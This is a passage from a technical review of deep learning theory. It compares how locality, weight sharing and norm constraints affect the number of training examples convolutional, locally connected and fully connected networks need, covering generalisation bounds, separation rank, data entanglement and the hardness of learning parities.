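Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that these targets don't resemble image recognition, where a local object can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. They divide the input into $k$ patches of $q$ pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains an unknown pattern $w$ or its negative $-w$, and normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every pixel. The label is $+1$ for $w$ and $-1$ for $-w$.

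All three networks have one hidden layer of $k$ units. In the local ones, each unit reads one patch. The activation function outputs zero for small inputs, which lets the network ignore patches that contain only noise. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples are:

| Network | At least | At most | $k=16$, $q=64$, $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $\sigma^2k^2q$ | not given | at least 16,384 |
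| Locally connected | $\sigma^2kq$ | $\sigma^2k(k+q)$ | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| Convolutional | not given | $\sigma^2(k+q)$ | at most 80 |

The pattern can appear in $k$ places, and a network without weight sharing must learn to recognise it in each place separately. Only about $1/k$ of the examples therefore help with any one place. In a fully connected network, rotational symmetry means the pattern could point in any direction in the space of $kq$ pixels, so each place requires on the order of $\sigma^2kq$ relevant examples. In a locally connected network, each unit has only $q$ weights, so each place requires on the order of $\sigma^2q$ relevant examples. A convolutional network can use every example to learn a single pattern of $q$ pixels.

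In the example, locality and sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 12.8. Here the upper bounds come from an actual algorithm, two steps of gradient descent with a limit on the length of each weight vector. The first step aligns the weights slightly with the pattern. This is enough for the activation function to suppress most of the noise patches, so the second step can recover the pattern.

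The model is closer to image recognition, but it still favors local networks because the pattern always fits exactly into one of their patches. In a photograph, an object can lie across the boundary between two patches, and there may be several objects.

### Learning curves of convolutional kernels

These tasks have simple targets, determined by a limited number of unknown coefficients. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) instead considers targets of the form $\sum_ig(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is a patch of $t$ neighbouring inputs and $g$ is a random function that may be quite rough.

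Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training make the same predictions as kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the architecture. For a convolutional network with filters of size $s$, the kernel compares every patch of one input with every patch of the other, while for a locally connected network it compares only patches in the same position.

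If $s\ge t$ and the kernel's own smoothness is not too low, the squared error with $n$ noiseless examples falls like

$$n^{-a/s}\ \text{(convolutional)}\quad\text{and}\quad(n/r)^{-a/s}\ \text{(locally connected)},$$

where $r$ is the number of patches and a larger $a$ means a smoother $g$. The exponent depends on the filter size and not on the number of inputs. Sharing leaves the exponent unchanged and reduces the necessary data by a factor of $r$.

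These rates can be explained by splitting the target into waves of increasing frequency. With $n$ examples, kernel regression learns roughly the first $n$ waves, and the error is the part of the target in the remaining waves. A patch of $s$ inputs has about $F^s$ waves with frequency up to $F$, so $n$ examples cover frequencies up to about $n^{1/s}$. Without sharing, each patch has its own set of waves, which leaves only $n/r$ examples per patch.

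With nine inputs and $a=1$, as in the experiments, reducing the error tenfold should take 1,000 times as much data with filters of size 3 and a billion times as much with filters that cover the whole input. A locally connected kernel with nine patches should need nine times as much data as a convolutional one to reach any given error. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but the measured curves match its predictions from a few hundred examples on. The error of local kernels also fell faster with smaller filters on CIFAR-10.

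The exponent depends on $s$ even if the target's patches are smaller, because kernel regression cannot adapt to them. If $s<t$, the error never falls to zero. Deep convolutional networks in the same infinitely wide limit, however, can adapt to the target's spatial scale, as Favero (2025) shows in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) also supports locality, with a generalisation guarantee that requires neither shared weights nor pooling.

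### Why the savings differ

Sharing saves a factor of nearly $d$ in Wang and Wu's task but doesn't affect the exponent in kernel regression. These results are compatible. Favero and colleagues keep the input size fixed while the number of examples grows, so a saving of $r$ is a constant factor, even if $r$ is in the thousands. In the tasks studied by Wang and Wu and by Lahoti and colleagues, the input grows, and so does the number of positions.

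How much locality saves depends mainly on the target. A quadratic function of $d$ variables has about $d^2/2$ coefficients, so even a method that ignores locality can learn it from on the order of $d^2$ examples, and locality saves a factor of about $d$. A rough function of $d$ variables has no such short description, so a method that ignores locality suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and locality saves an exponential amount.

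The learning algorithm also matters, because kernel regression can't learn which inputs are relevant, whereas a convolutional network with trained weights can. In one experiment by Wang and Wu, the target was the sum of the first and last of 4,096 inputs. A six-layer convolutional network with about 360 free weights learned it from 400 examples, while a small fully connected network and linear regression fitted the training data but failed on new inputs. Fully connected networks can also learn locality when they are trained on images, which lack rotational symmetry. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, cite work by Ingrosso and Goldt in which such networks developed localised filters by themselves.

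Mori and Weber also compute the effect of sharing exactly in one setting. The target applies a single filter at $r$ positions, each with a large number $D$ of features, and sums the results. Training uses each example once. If the positions are statistically independent, a locally connected network goes through exactly the same errors as a convolutional one but needs $r$ times as many examples to reach each error level. This is because the shared filter receives a gradient from all $r$ positions at each step, while each separate filter receives one only from its own position.

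In this setting, locality saves only a logarithmic factor. Convolutional networks whose filters cover as many positions as the target's need on the order of $D$ examples, and those with larger filters need on the order of $D\log D$. The saving is small because $r$ is fixed, so a larger filter multiplies the number of weights by only a constant. The logarithm arises because a larger filter can represent the target in several shifted versions. At first, training makes equal progress towards mirror-image versions and stalls. It resumes only once a small random imbalance in the initial weights, of order $1/\sqrt D$, has grown large enough to favour one version.

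### Correlated positions and hierarchical targets

Neighbouring parts of a natural image are similar, which can reduce or reverse the advantage of sharing. Mori and Weber give every pair of positions the same correlation $c$ and add noise to the labels. With a constant learning rate, the noise keeps the weights fluctuating around the solution, so some error remains however long training lasts. For a small learning rate and a target filter of standard size, this remaining error is proportional to

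$$\frac{r}{\sqrt3}+\frac{r(r-1)c}{\sqrt{4-c^2}}$$

for the convolutional network, and to the first term alone for the locally connected one. With $r=6$ and $c=0.5$, the convolutional network's error is 3.2 times as large. Its errors at different positions all come from the same filter, so they tend to have the same sign when the inputs are similar. The separate filters of a locally connected network make independent errors, which partly cancel.

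This comparison uses the same learning rate for both networks. If each instead uses the best constant learning rate for the planned length of training, the locally connected network is more accurate after short training and the convolutional network is more accurate after long training. The stronger the correlation, the longer the convolutional network takes to overtake. The model leaves out the fall in correlation with distance seen in real images, so it does not predict when the convolutional network would overtake on photographs.

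For hierarchical targets, weight sharing may help by more than a constant factor. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) trains networks on sequences generated by several levels of hidden variables. The test loss falls in steps as a network learns to infer more of the hierarchy. Locally connected networks matched convolutional ones for the first two steps, which correspond to the lowest level, but needed noticeably more training for the third step and more still for the fourth. From there on, their loss curve had the same shape as a transformer's. The paper attributes convolutional networks' better scaling at the later steps mainly to weight sharing. The kernel result, in which sharing changes only the constant, applies to targets with a single level of patches and may not extend to deeper hierarchies.

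## Capacity measured by weight norms in overparameterised networks

Guarantees based on the number of free weights are useful only if there are more training examples than weights, which is rarely true of practical image classifiers. If capacity is measured by the size of the weights instead, sparse connections can lower it even in a network with far more weights than training examples, but the resulting guarantees are loose.

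### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random choices from its ten classes, then trained standard networks on them. The networks fitted almost all of the random labels, even though these had no relation to the images. They didn't have to change any training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

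| Network | Free weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, all four networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, which is chance level. Convolutional networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of over a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

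Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions fits random signs. These networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity must be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound based on it is useless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the class were simple, training and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would be high too, but it is almost zero.

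Memorising labels doesn't take many weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ entries. All hidden units compute the same weighted sum of an input's entries, with weights chosen so that each input has a different sum. Each unit has a threshold just below a different one of these sums. The input with the smallest sum activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one after another to match the labels. The images in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 2,352 entries, so 102,352 weights are enough to fit them, and the Inception network has 16 times as many.

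Inception and the fully connected network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights, and both fit random labels perfectly. But when they are trained on true labels, their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points. Neither the number of weights nor the ability to memorise explains this difference.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, doesn't explain generalisation either. It raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit random labels, but AlexNet could not.

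### Why small weights limit capacity

A network may need larger weights to fit random labels than to fit true ones. A bound that depends on the size of the trained weights could then be small for true labels and large for random ones.

The simplest case is a linear function $w\cdot x$ whose weight vector has length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most 1. For given random signs $s_i$, the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i s_ix_i$, so the Rademacher complexity is

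$$\frac Bn\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n s_ix_i\Big|\le\frac{B}{\sqrt n}.$$

The inequality holds because the products of different terms average to zero, so the mean squared length is at most $n$. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With a million weights, 10,000 examples and $B=5$, it is 0.05, whereas the square root of the ratio of weights to examples is 10. Fitting random ±1 labels on 10,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1 requires a weight vector of length 100, which raises the bound to 1.

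Norms do not fully explain generalisation, even for linear functions. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with the smallest-norm solution. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised this norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. A norm depends on how the inputs are represented, so a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions.

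### Three bounds for convolutional networks

A convolutional layer is a large matrix that repeats the same filter at many positions. Bounds for fully connected networks use the norm of the whole matrix, which grows with the number of positions. Three newer bounds avoid this growth in different ways.

**Counting free weights.** Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, use the distance that the weights move during training. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Initially, every layer has spectral norm 1. Let $\beta$ be the sum over layers of the spectral norm of the change in the layer's matrix. For a network with $W$ free weights and a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most $\lambda$, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

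$$C\sqrt{\frac{W(\beta+\log\lambda)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\beta\ge5$. The constant $C$ is unspecified, and the size of the image does not matter.

In the proof, a layer that has moved by $\beta_i$ has spectral norm at most $1+\beta_i$, so the network lengthens a vector by a factor of at most $\prod_i(1+\beta_i)\le e^\beta$. A small change in a filter therefore changes the loss by at most $\lambda e^\beta$ times the size of the change. The metric entropy is about $W$ times the logarithm of this factor, so $e^\beta$ adds only $\beta$ to the logarithm.

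Long and Sedghi compare this with an older bound for fully connected networks, using an example where every layer starts as the identity and training adds the same small number to each weight. With five layers, 3 by 3 filters, ten channels, 32 by 32 images and an increase of 1/9 per weight, their main term is $474/\sqrt n$ and the older one is about $2 \times 10^9/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. But $474/\sqrt n$ falls below 1 only with more than about 225,000 examples, even though the network has only 4,500 free weights. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also notes that the bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.

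**Counting each filter's norm once.** Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, treat every patch of every image as a separate data point. For linear functions with norm at most $a$ on $N$ data points of length at most $b$, the metric entropy at distance $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{36a^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log_2\Big(\frac{8abN}{\varepsilon}+6N+1\Big).$$

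A filter applied at 1,024 positions in 50,000 images has about 51 million data points instead of 50,000. With $a=b=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this increases the logarithm only from 22 to 32. The argument requires the same filter at every position, because each separate filter would need its own covering.

The full bound combines the filters' distances from their initial values with the product of the layers' spectral norms. If ten layers each have spectral norm 2, this product is 1,024. Long and Sedghi's bound contains only the logarithm of the product, but has an extra factor of $\sqrt W$. Ledent and colleagues explain that the proof allows either quantity inside the logarithm, but not both.

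They also object that Long and Sedghi's bound stays at least as large as $\sqrt{W/n}$ even if the weights barely move. This is true of the formula above, but Long and Sedghi also prove a bound for $\beta<5$ whose main term, $\beta\lambda\sqrt{W/n}$, shrinks with $\beta$. For Inception on CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{W/n}$ is 5.7, so with $\lambda=C=1$ this term is below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.17.

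**Multiplying filter norms.** Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, do not require shared weights. They take the Frobenius norm of each filter, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For each layer they find the largest filter norm at any position, and $\rho$ is the product of these numbers over all layers (with the spectral norm for the last one). If a unit in layer $l$ reads $q_l$ positions, the largest $q_l$ is $q$, and $x_{ij}$ is pixel $j$ of image $i$, the Rademacher complexity is at most

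$$\frac\rho n\big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln(2q)}\big)\sqrt{q_1q_2\cdots q_L\,\max_j\sum_{i=1}^n|x_{ij}|^2}.$$

Here fan-in counts positions, not channels, so a 3 by 3 filter has fan-in 9 regardless of the number of input channels. The number of channels affects the bound only through the norms.

| Bound | Main term, ignoring constants and logarithms | Effect of separate filters at $r$ positions | Effect of depth |
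|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Sedghi | $\sqrt{W\beta/n}$ | $W$ grows up to $r$-fold | distances add up |
| Ledent and colleagues | spectral norms × filter distances$/\sqrt n$ | each filter counts separately | spectral norms multiply |
| Galanti and colleagues | $\rho\sqrt{L\,q_1\cdots q_L/n}$ | none, if the norms stay the same | norms and fan-ins multiply |

### The proof on a binary tree

Suppose a network has $2^L$ inputs and one channel, and each unit takes input from two units in the layer below. The output is $w_1\sigma(u)+w_2\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and $u$ and $v$ are the outputs of two smaller trees. The proof bounds how well the large tree can fit random signs in terms of how well the smaller trees can.

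Let $S_u=\sum_i s_i\sigma(u(x_i))$ measure how well the left tree matches the signs, and define $S_v$ in the same way for the right tree. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|w_1S_u+w_2S_v|\le|w|\sqrt{S_u^2+S_v^2}\le|w|\,\sqrt2\,\max(|S_u|,|S_v|).$$

The factor depends on the fan-in, and with $q$ inputs instead of two it would be $\sqrt q$. Units elsewhere in the layer do not affect it, because the sum includes only this unit's inputs.

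The next step removes the ReLU. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values, so applying it does not help a class fit random signs, though the absolute values introduce a factor of 2. The remaining tree has one level fewer, and the same two steps apply to it.

After $L$ levels, the weights have contributed a factor of $\rho$ and the fan-ins a factor of $2^{L/2}$. Only a single pixel remains, and its signed sum $\sum_i s_ix_{ij}$ is typically about $\sqrt{\sum_i x_{ij}^2}$.

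The factors of 2 would multiply to $2^L$, or 256 for eight levels. To avoid this, Galanti and colleagues use a method by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir. They carry out the argument for the exponential of the signed sum and take the logarithm at the end, which turns the factor $2^L$ into a term $L\ln2$. The path could end at any of $2^L$ pixels, and allowing for all of them adds another $L\ln2$. Together these terms give the factor $1+\sqrt{2L\ln4}$, which is 5.7 for eight levels.

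The factor $2^{L/2}$ often cancels. If all pixels are equally bright on average, $2^L\sum_i x_{ij}^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the images, so the bound becomes the product of $\rho/\sqrt n$, the typical length of an image and the depth factor. The same happens in any tree that reads each pixel once, because its fan-ins multiply to the number of pixels. Reducing the fan-in therefore doesn't improve the bound by itself, because the tree then needs more levels.

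If filters overlap, the cancellation is incomplete. With four stacked 3 by 3 layers of stride 1, each output depends on only 81 pixels, but the layers' fan-ins multiply to 6,561. This leaves an extra factor of $\sqrt{6{,}561/81}=9$.

### The gain over the dense bound

The bound of Golowich and co-authors for fully connected networks has the same form but uses the Frobenius norm of each layer's whole matrix. In the binary tree with shared filters, layer $l$ contains $2^{L-l}$ copies of its filter, so its matrix norm is $2^{(L-l)/2}$ times the filter norm. Multiplying over all layers gives an extra factor of

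$$\prod_{l=1}^L2^{(L-l)/2}=2^{L(L-1)/4}.$$

When all pixels are equally bright, the sparse bound is smaller than the dense bound by this factor. With $L=8$, or 256 inputs, the factor is $2^{14}=16{,}384$. Both bounds fall like $1/\sqrt n$, so the dense bound requires about 268 million times as many examples to give the same guarantee. If all the brightness is in one pixel, $2^{L/2}=16$ no longer cancels, and the sparse bound is smaller by a factor of 1,024.

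For example, suppose every filter has norm 1 and every image has length 1. With 10,000 examples, the sparse bound on the complexity is 0.057, and the dense bound is above 160. The class is not trivial, because the output is 1 when both weights of each filter are $1/\sqrt2$ and all pixels are equal and positive.

The dense bound is much larger because it covers many more networks. In every layer of a fully connected network, the weights of a single unit could account for all of a large matrix norm. In the sparse class, each filter has its own norm limit and each unit takes input from only two others.

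### The CIFAR-5m experiment

Galanti and colleagues tested their bound on two classes of CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Their network had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 246,886 weights in total. They trained it five times for each sample size, with each run lasting 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They used squared loss and fixed the norms of all layers except the last, to which they applied weight decay. The table includes $\sqrt{W/n}$ for comparison.

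| Training examples | $\rho/\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{W/n}$ | Gap between training and test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.45 | 22.2 | 0.182 |
| 4,000 | 1.09 | 7.9 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 7.0 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 5.0 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 0.001 |

$\rho/\sqrt n$ was below 1 from 5,000 examples on, and at 5,000 the network had about 50 times as many weights as examples. Galanti and colleagues call it a relatively tight estimate of the gap, but at 10,000 examples it was 52 times the gap. Between 2,000 and 20,000 examples, the gap fell by a factor of 12, while $\rho/\sqrt n$ fell by a factor of only 3.5 because $\rho$ barely changed. At 10,000 examples, a second network with one more fully connected layer had nearly the same gap, 0.014, but its $\rho/\sqrt n$ was 2.98.

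$\rho/\sqrt n$ is only the leading term of the bound. The four convolutional layers each have a fan-in of 9 and the last layer takes input from 25 positions, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{9^4\times25}=405$. The factor for depth is 7.3. If a pixel has a typical length of 1, the theorem's bound on the error rate with 10,000 examples is about 2,000. The theorem also assumes zero training error, but the training error here was 3.5%.

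*Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues), a version revised for a conference later in 2023, allows for training errors and computes the full bound. Its experiments use MNIST instead of CIFAR-5m, and networks with 2 by 2 filters. For three convolutional layers, the paper describes its bound as "surprisingly close to 1", while the other bounds tested, including those of Long and Sedghi and of Ledent and colleagues, were much larger. The paper's bound hardly changed with more channels but grew exponentially with more layers. A bound near 1 still gives no useful guarantee, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

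The revised bound is also too small, because its proof wrongly replaces a sum over all positions in the last layer's input with the largest term in the sum. A weight vector of fixed norm can use every position at once. For example, for linear functions with a weight vector of norm at most 1 and a single training input with 1,024 entries, all equal to 1, the Rademacher complexity is 32, but the revised formula gives 2.2. In the MNIST network with three convolutional layers, the last layer's input has about 25 by 25 positions, so the obvious correction increases the bound at least 25-fold. The earlier version avoids this problem because it includes the last layer's fan-in.

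Galanti and colleagues prove that a norm-based guarantee can exploit sparse connections without weight sharing. They conclude that sparsity, not weight sharing, is critical to the success of convolutional networks. However, two networks with the same upper bound may need very different amounts of data, as Wang and Wu's locally connected and convolutional networks do.

A large-scale experiment by Jiang and colleagues also provides evidence against norm-based bounds in general. Several of the bounds were very loose and tended to be larger for networks with lower test error. Galanti and colleagues suggest that the loss function was responsible, because Jiang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the weights after the network has fitted every example.

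### Learning rates under a norm limit

A learning rate also requires knowing how well networks with limited norms approximate the target. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) work this out for compositional targets, whose steps each take few inputs, in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*. They require the product of all layers' Frobenius norms, adjusted for biases, to be at most $K$. The network can have any width above a certain minimum.

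A wide network can be accurate without a large norm because many small weights can replace a few large ones. For example, $N$ units $\sigma(x-t_i)$ with evenly spaced thresholds $t_i$ between 0 and 1 and output weights of $2/N$ approximate $x^2$ on the unit interval. Adding units improves the approximation, but the product of the two layers' norms stays between 2.3 and 2.4 for any $N$ from 10 to 1,000. Huang and colleagues build products and polynomials from wide networks that compute squares, then join the networks for individual nodes according to the target's graph.

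For a binary tree with $d$ inputs, let $\alpha$ be the effective smoothness of the hardest node. With $n$ examples, the excess risk of the network with the lowest empirical risk is at most of order

$$n^{-\alpha/(c\log_2d+2\alpha)},$$

where $c=6$ if every node has smoothness at most 1, and $c$ is larger for smoother nodes. The number of inputs enters the exponent only through its logarithm. The constant in front also depends on $d$, but Huang and colleagues show that in their approximation bound it grows no faster than a power of $d$.

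For the eight-variable tree with Lipschitz nodes, the squared approximation error is of order $K^{-1/9}$ and the estimation error is of order $K/\sqrt n$. They are equal at $K=n^{9/20}$, where both are $n^{-1/20}$. With a million examples and constants set to one, each error is 0.5, compared with 0.001 for the rate $n^{-1/2}$ that Schmidt-Hieber, and later Kohler and Langer, obtain by limiting the number of weights. Reaching 0.01 would take $10^{40}$ examples instead of $10^4$.

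| Inputs | Rate for tree targets, limited norm | Rate for tree targets, limited number of weights | Minimax rate for all Lipschitz targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $n^{-1/20}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/5}$ |
| 128 | $n^{-1/44}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/65}$ |
| 1,024 | $n^{-1/62}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/513}$ |

With eight inputs, the new guarantee for tree targets is weaker than the minimax rate for Lipschitz functions with no further structure. Among trees whose number of inputs is a power of two, the guarantee is stronger than that rate only with 128 or more inputs.

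Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than the minimax benchmark and that they have no matching lower bounds, so the slow rates may come from the proof rather than the networks. The rates are slow partly because the estimation error is $K/\sqrt n$, which prevents any rate better than $n^{-1/2}$, however smooth the target is. An analysis that counts weights has an estimation error of about $W/n$, so its rate can approach $1/n$. Huang and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis of the networks close to the best one might give faster rates, but this is largely an open problem for deep networks with limited norms.

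Huang and colleagues bound the estimation error with a result of Golowich and co-authors that covers every fully connected network with norm at most $K$ and does not use sparse connections. Their approximating network is sparse, but the guarantee applies to training over the whole fully connected class, so the gain over general smooth targets comes from the target's structure. The multi-index model $g(Lx)$, in which $g$ takes a few weighted sums of all the inputs, also benefits. For two sums and a Lipschitz $g$, the rate is $n^{-1/16}$ regardless of the number of inputs, although this target is not compositionally sparse in their framework because each sum depends on every input.

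## Limits set by the target and by training

Low capacity is useful only if the connections suit the target and training can find the right weights. A tree that uses each input once can't compute $xy+z$ if it combines $x$ with $z$ first, but only because each node outputs a single number. In a convolutional network, each position outputs several numbers, one per channel, so a network that groups its inputs badly may still compute the target if it has enough channels.

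### Grouping the wrong inputs

Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, calculate how many channels are enough. They split the inputs into two sets $A$ and $B$ and define the separation rank of a function $f$ as the smallest $R$ for which

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{R}g_j(x_A)\,h_j(x_B).$$

For example, suppose eight inputs are each 0 or 1, and the target is

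$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-2x_ix_{i+4}).$$

The function $f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{4}(-1)^{x_i x_{i+4}}$ of eight binary inputs equals −1 if an odd number of the pairs $(x_i,x_{i+4})$ are $(1,1)$, and 1 otherwise. Each factor equals $1-2x_i x_{i+4}$, a sum of two products, so multiplying out the four factors gives 16 terms. Each term is a function of the first four inputs times a function of the last four. No shorter sum of such terms equals $f$, so the separation rank for this split is 16.

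Cohen and Shashua's theorem applies to networks that multiply values instead of using ReLU. Each layer forms weighted sums of the channels at every position, then multiplies the results across the positions it merges. If the last merge joins the two halves of the input, the output is a sum with one product per channel, so its separation rank is at most the number of channels. A tree that pairs neighbouring inputs therefore needs at least 16 channels for this target.

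A tree that pairs $x_i$ with $x_{i+4}$ needs only two channels. At input $i$, they hold 1 and $x_i$. Merging a pair gives 1 and $x_ix_{i+4}$, and a weighted sum of these is one factor of the target. The remaining layers multiply the factors. The table gives the separation rank between the inputs below a node and all other inputs.

| Inputs below the node | Tree pairing neighbours | Tree pairing $x_i$ with $x_{i+4}$ |
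|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

With 1,024 inputs, the first tree needs $2^{512}$ channels and the second still needs two. Allowing a small error barely reduces the number of channels the first tree needs. If all inputs are equally likely, the best sum of $R$ products in the eight-input example has a mean squared error of $1-R/16$, so the first tree with eight channels has an error of at least 0.5.

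Standard image networks merge 2 by 2 blocks of neighbouring positions. For a 32 by 32 image split into its top and bottom halves, the separation rank is at most the number of channels in the last hidden layer. A checkerboard split divides every block, and the rank can then reach at least $2^{256}$ with only two channels per layer. Almost every setting of the weights gives the highest rank the network can reach. In a network with one hidden layer, the rank is at most the number of channels for every split, so such a network would need at least $2^{256}$ channels to reproduce most of the functions the deep network computes.

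Cohen and Shashua tested this on images of random blobs with holes. One task was to judge how free of holes a blob was, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and the other was to judge its left-right symmetry. Networks that merged 2 by 2 blocks did better on the first task, and networks that merged each pixel with its mirror images did better on the second. Networks with one hidden layer reached only about 62% and 77% accuracy on the two tasks, even with 4,096 channels. Deep networks with the unsuitable grouping were more accurate, with at most 128 channels per layer.

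Deep ReLU networks showed the same pattern in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover them. A single unit $\sigma(u-v)$, with $u$ computed from one half of the input and $v$ from the other, can have a high separation rank. ReLU networks may therefore need fewer channels than the theorem requires when the inputs are grouped badly.

### Do the data suit local connections?

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, turn this idea into a condition on the data. Suppose each input variable takes finitely many values and the label is 1 or −1. The data then define a table with one entry for each possible input, which is its probability times its average label. For any split of the variables, one can arrange the table as a matrix, with a row for each setting of the first set and a column for each setting of the second.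 If the matrix has singular values $s_j$ and $\rho_j=s_j^2/\sum_is_i^2$, the entanglement across the split is

$$-\sum_j\rho_j\ln\rho_j.$$

The term "entanglement" comes from quantum physics, where the same formula measures how strongly two groups of particles depend on each other. The entanglement is 0 if the matrix has a single nonzero singular value, and $\ln R$ if it has $R$ nonzero singular values, all equal. In the eight-input example with equally likely inputs, it is $\ln16\approx2.8$ between the first four inputs and the last four, but 0 between two halves that keep each pair $(x_i,x_{i+4})$ together.

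The theorem is about binary trees with $R$ channels that multiply values, as before. Only certain splits matter, namely those between the inputs below one node and all the others. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the data table and the closest table the network can produce, after scaling both to length 1. For $d$ inputs, Alexander and colleagues prove:

- To reach distance $\varepsilon$, every one of these splits must have entanglement of at most $\ln R+2\varepsilon\ln D+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $D$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix.
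- If every one of them has entanglement of at most $\varepsilon^2\ln R/(8d-12)$, the network can reach distance $\varepsilon$.

The paper describes low entanglement as necessary and sufficient, but the thresholds for the two conditions are far apart. For 2,048 binary inputs, 1,000 channels and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the necessary threshold is about 21 for a split into halves, and the sufficient threshold is about $4\times10^{-8}$. The theorem does not cover entanglement between these values. Alexander and colleagues note that the sufficient threshold must approach zero with $\varepsilon$ unless one knows more about the singular values.

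They also measured the effect of putting the inputs in the wrong order, using audio recordings of spoken commands with 2,048 features each. The more features they swapped at random, the higher the average entanglement and the lower the accuracy. They then tried to undo a complete scrambling without knowing the original order. Minimising entanglement directly takes too much computation, so their algorithm uses correlations between features instead. It splits the features into two equal halves with as little correlation between them as possible, then splits each half the same way, and so on.

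| Test accuracy | Original order | Scrambled | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4 (a recurrent network) | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

The convolutional network regained about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost. Alexander and colleagues suspect that scrambling destroys other useful structure, such as a sound meaning the same thing whenever it occurs. If so, grouping alone matters less than the fall in accuracy suggests.

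In tabular data, the order of the features is arbitrary. Rearranging them raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 82.5% to 91.2% on a DNA dataset, and by about two percentage points on two others. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that ignores feature order, was still more accurate on all three, with 96% on the DNA data.

### Why gradient descent fails on parities

Even when a suitable network exists, training may not find its weights. Parity is the standard example. A small tree of XOR gates computes it, but the gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter.

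Suppose the inputs are $d$ random bits, written as 1 and −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. At the start of training, the gradient for any weight is, up to sign, the average of the label times some function $g(x)$. This function depends on the network but not on the target. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular directions, and the squares of their averages with $g$ add up to at most the average of $g^2$. If $g$ is at most 1 in size, the squared gradient, averaged over all possible choices of $k$ inputs, is therefore at most

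$$\binom dk^{-1}.$$

There are about $3.3\times10^{23}$ parities of ten inputs chosen from 1,024, so a typical gradient is at most about $2\times10^{-12}$. Estimating a gradient from $n$ examples gives a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, which hides the signal unless $n$ is around $10^{23}$.

One hundred examples almost certainly contain enough information to identify the right parity, because a wrong one agrees with each label only half the time. If the labels have no errors, elimination can also find the right parity efficiently from slightly more than 1,024 examples, by treating the labels as linear equations modulo 2. The difficulty is therefore specific to gradient descent and similar methods that rely on averages over the data.

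Adding simpler terms to the target can remove the difficulty. For example, in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, the first term gives $x_1$ a gradient of its own, and a network that has learned $x_1$ can detect $x_2$ more easily. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that gradient methods learn such "staircase" functions efficiently.

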